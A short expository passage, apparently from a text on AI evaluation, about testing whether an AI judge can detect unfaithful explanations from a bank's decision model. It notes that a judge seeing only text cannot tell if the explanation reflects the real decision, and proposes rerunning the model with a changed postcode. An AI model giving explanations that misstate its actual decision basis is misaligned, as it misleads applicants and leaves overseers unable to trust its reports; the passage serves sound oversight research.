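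To test whether a judge can detect faithfulness, researchers need explanations they already know to be faithful or unfaithful, for example from models simple enough to read directly. A more capable judge may be better at spotting circular reasoning or false facts. But if it sees only the text, it can't tell whether a different model made the decision, and neither can a human rater. To check faithfulness, the judge would need access to the bank's model, so that it could change the applicant's postcode and run the model again.
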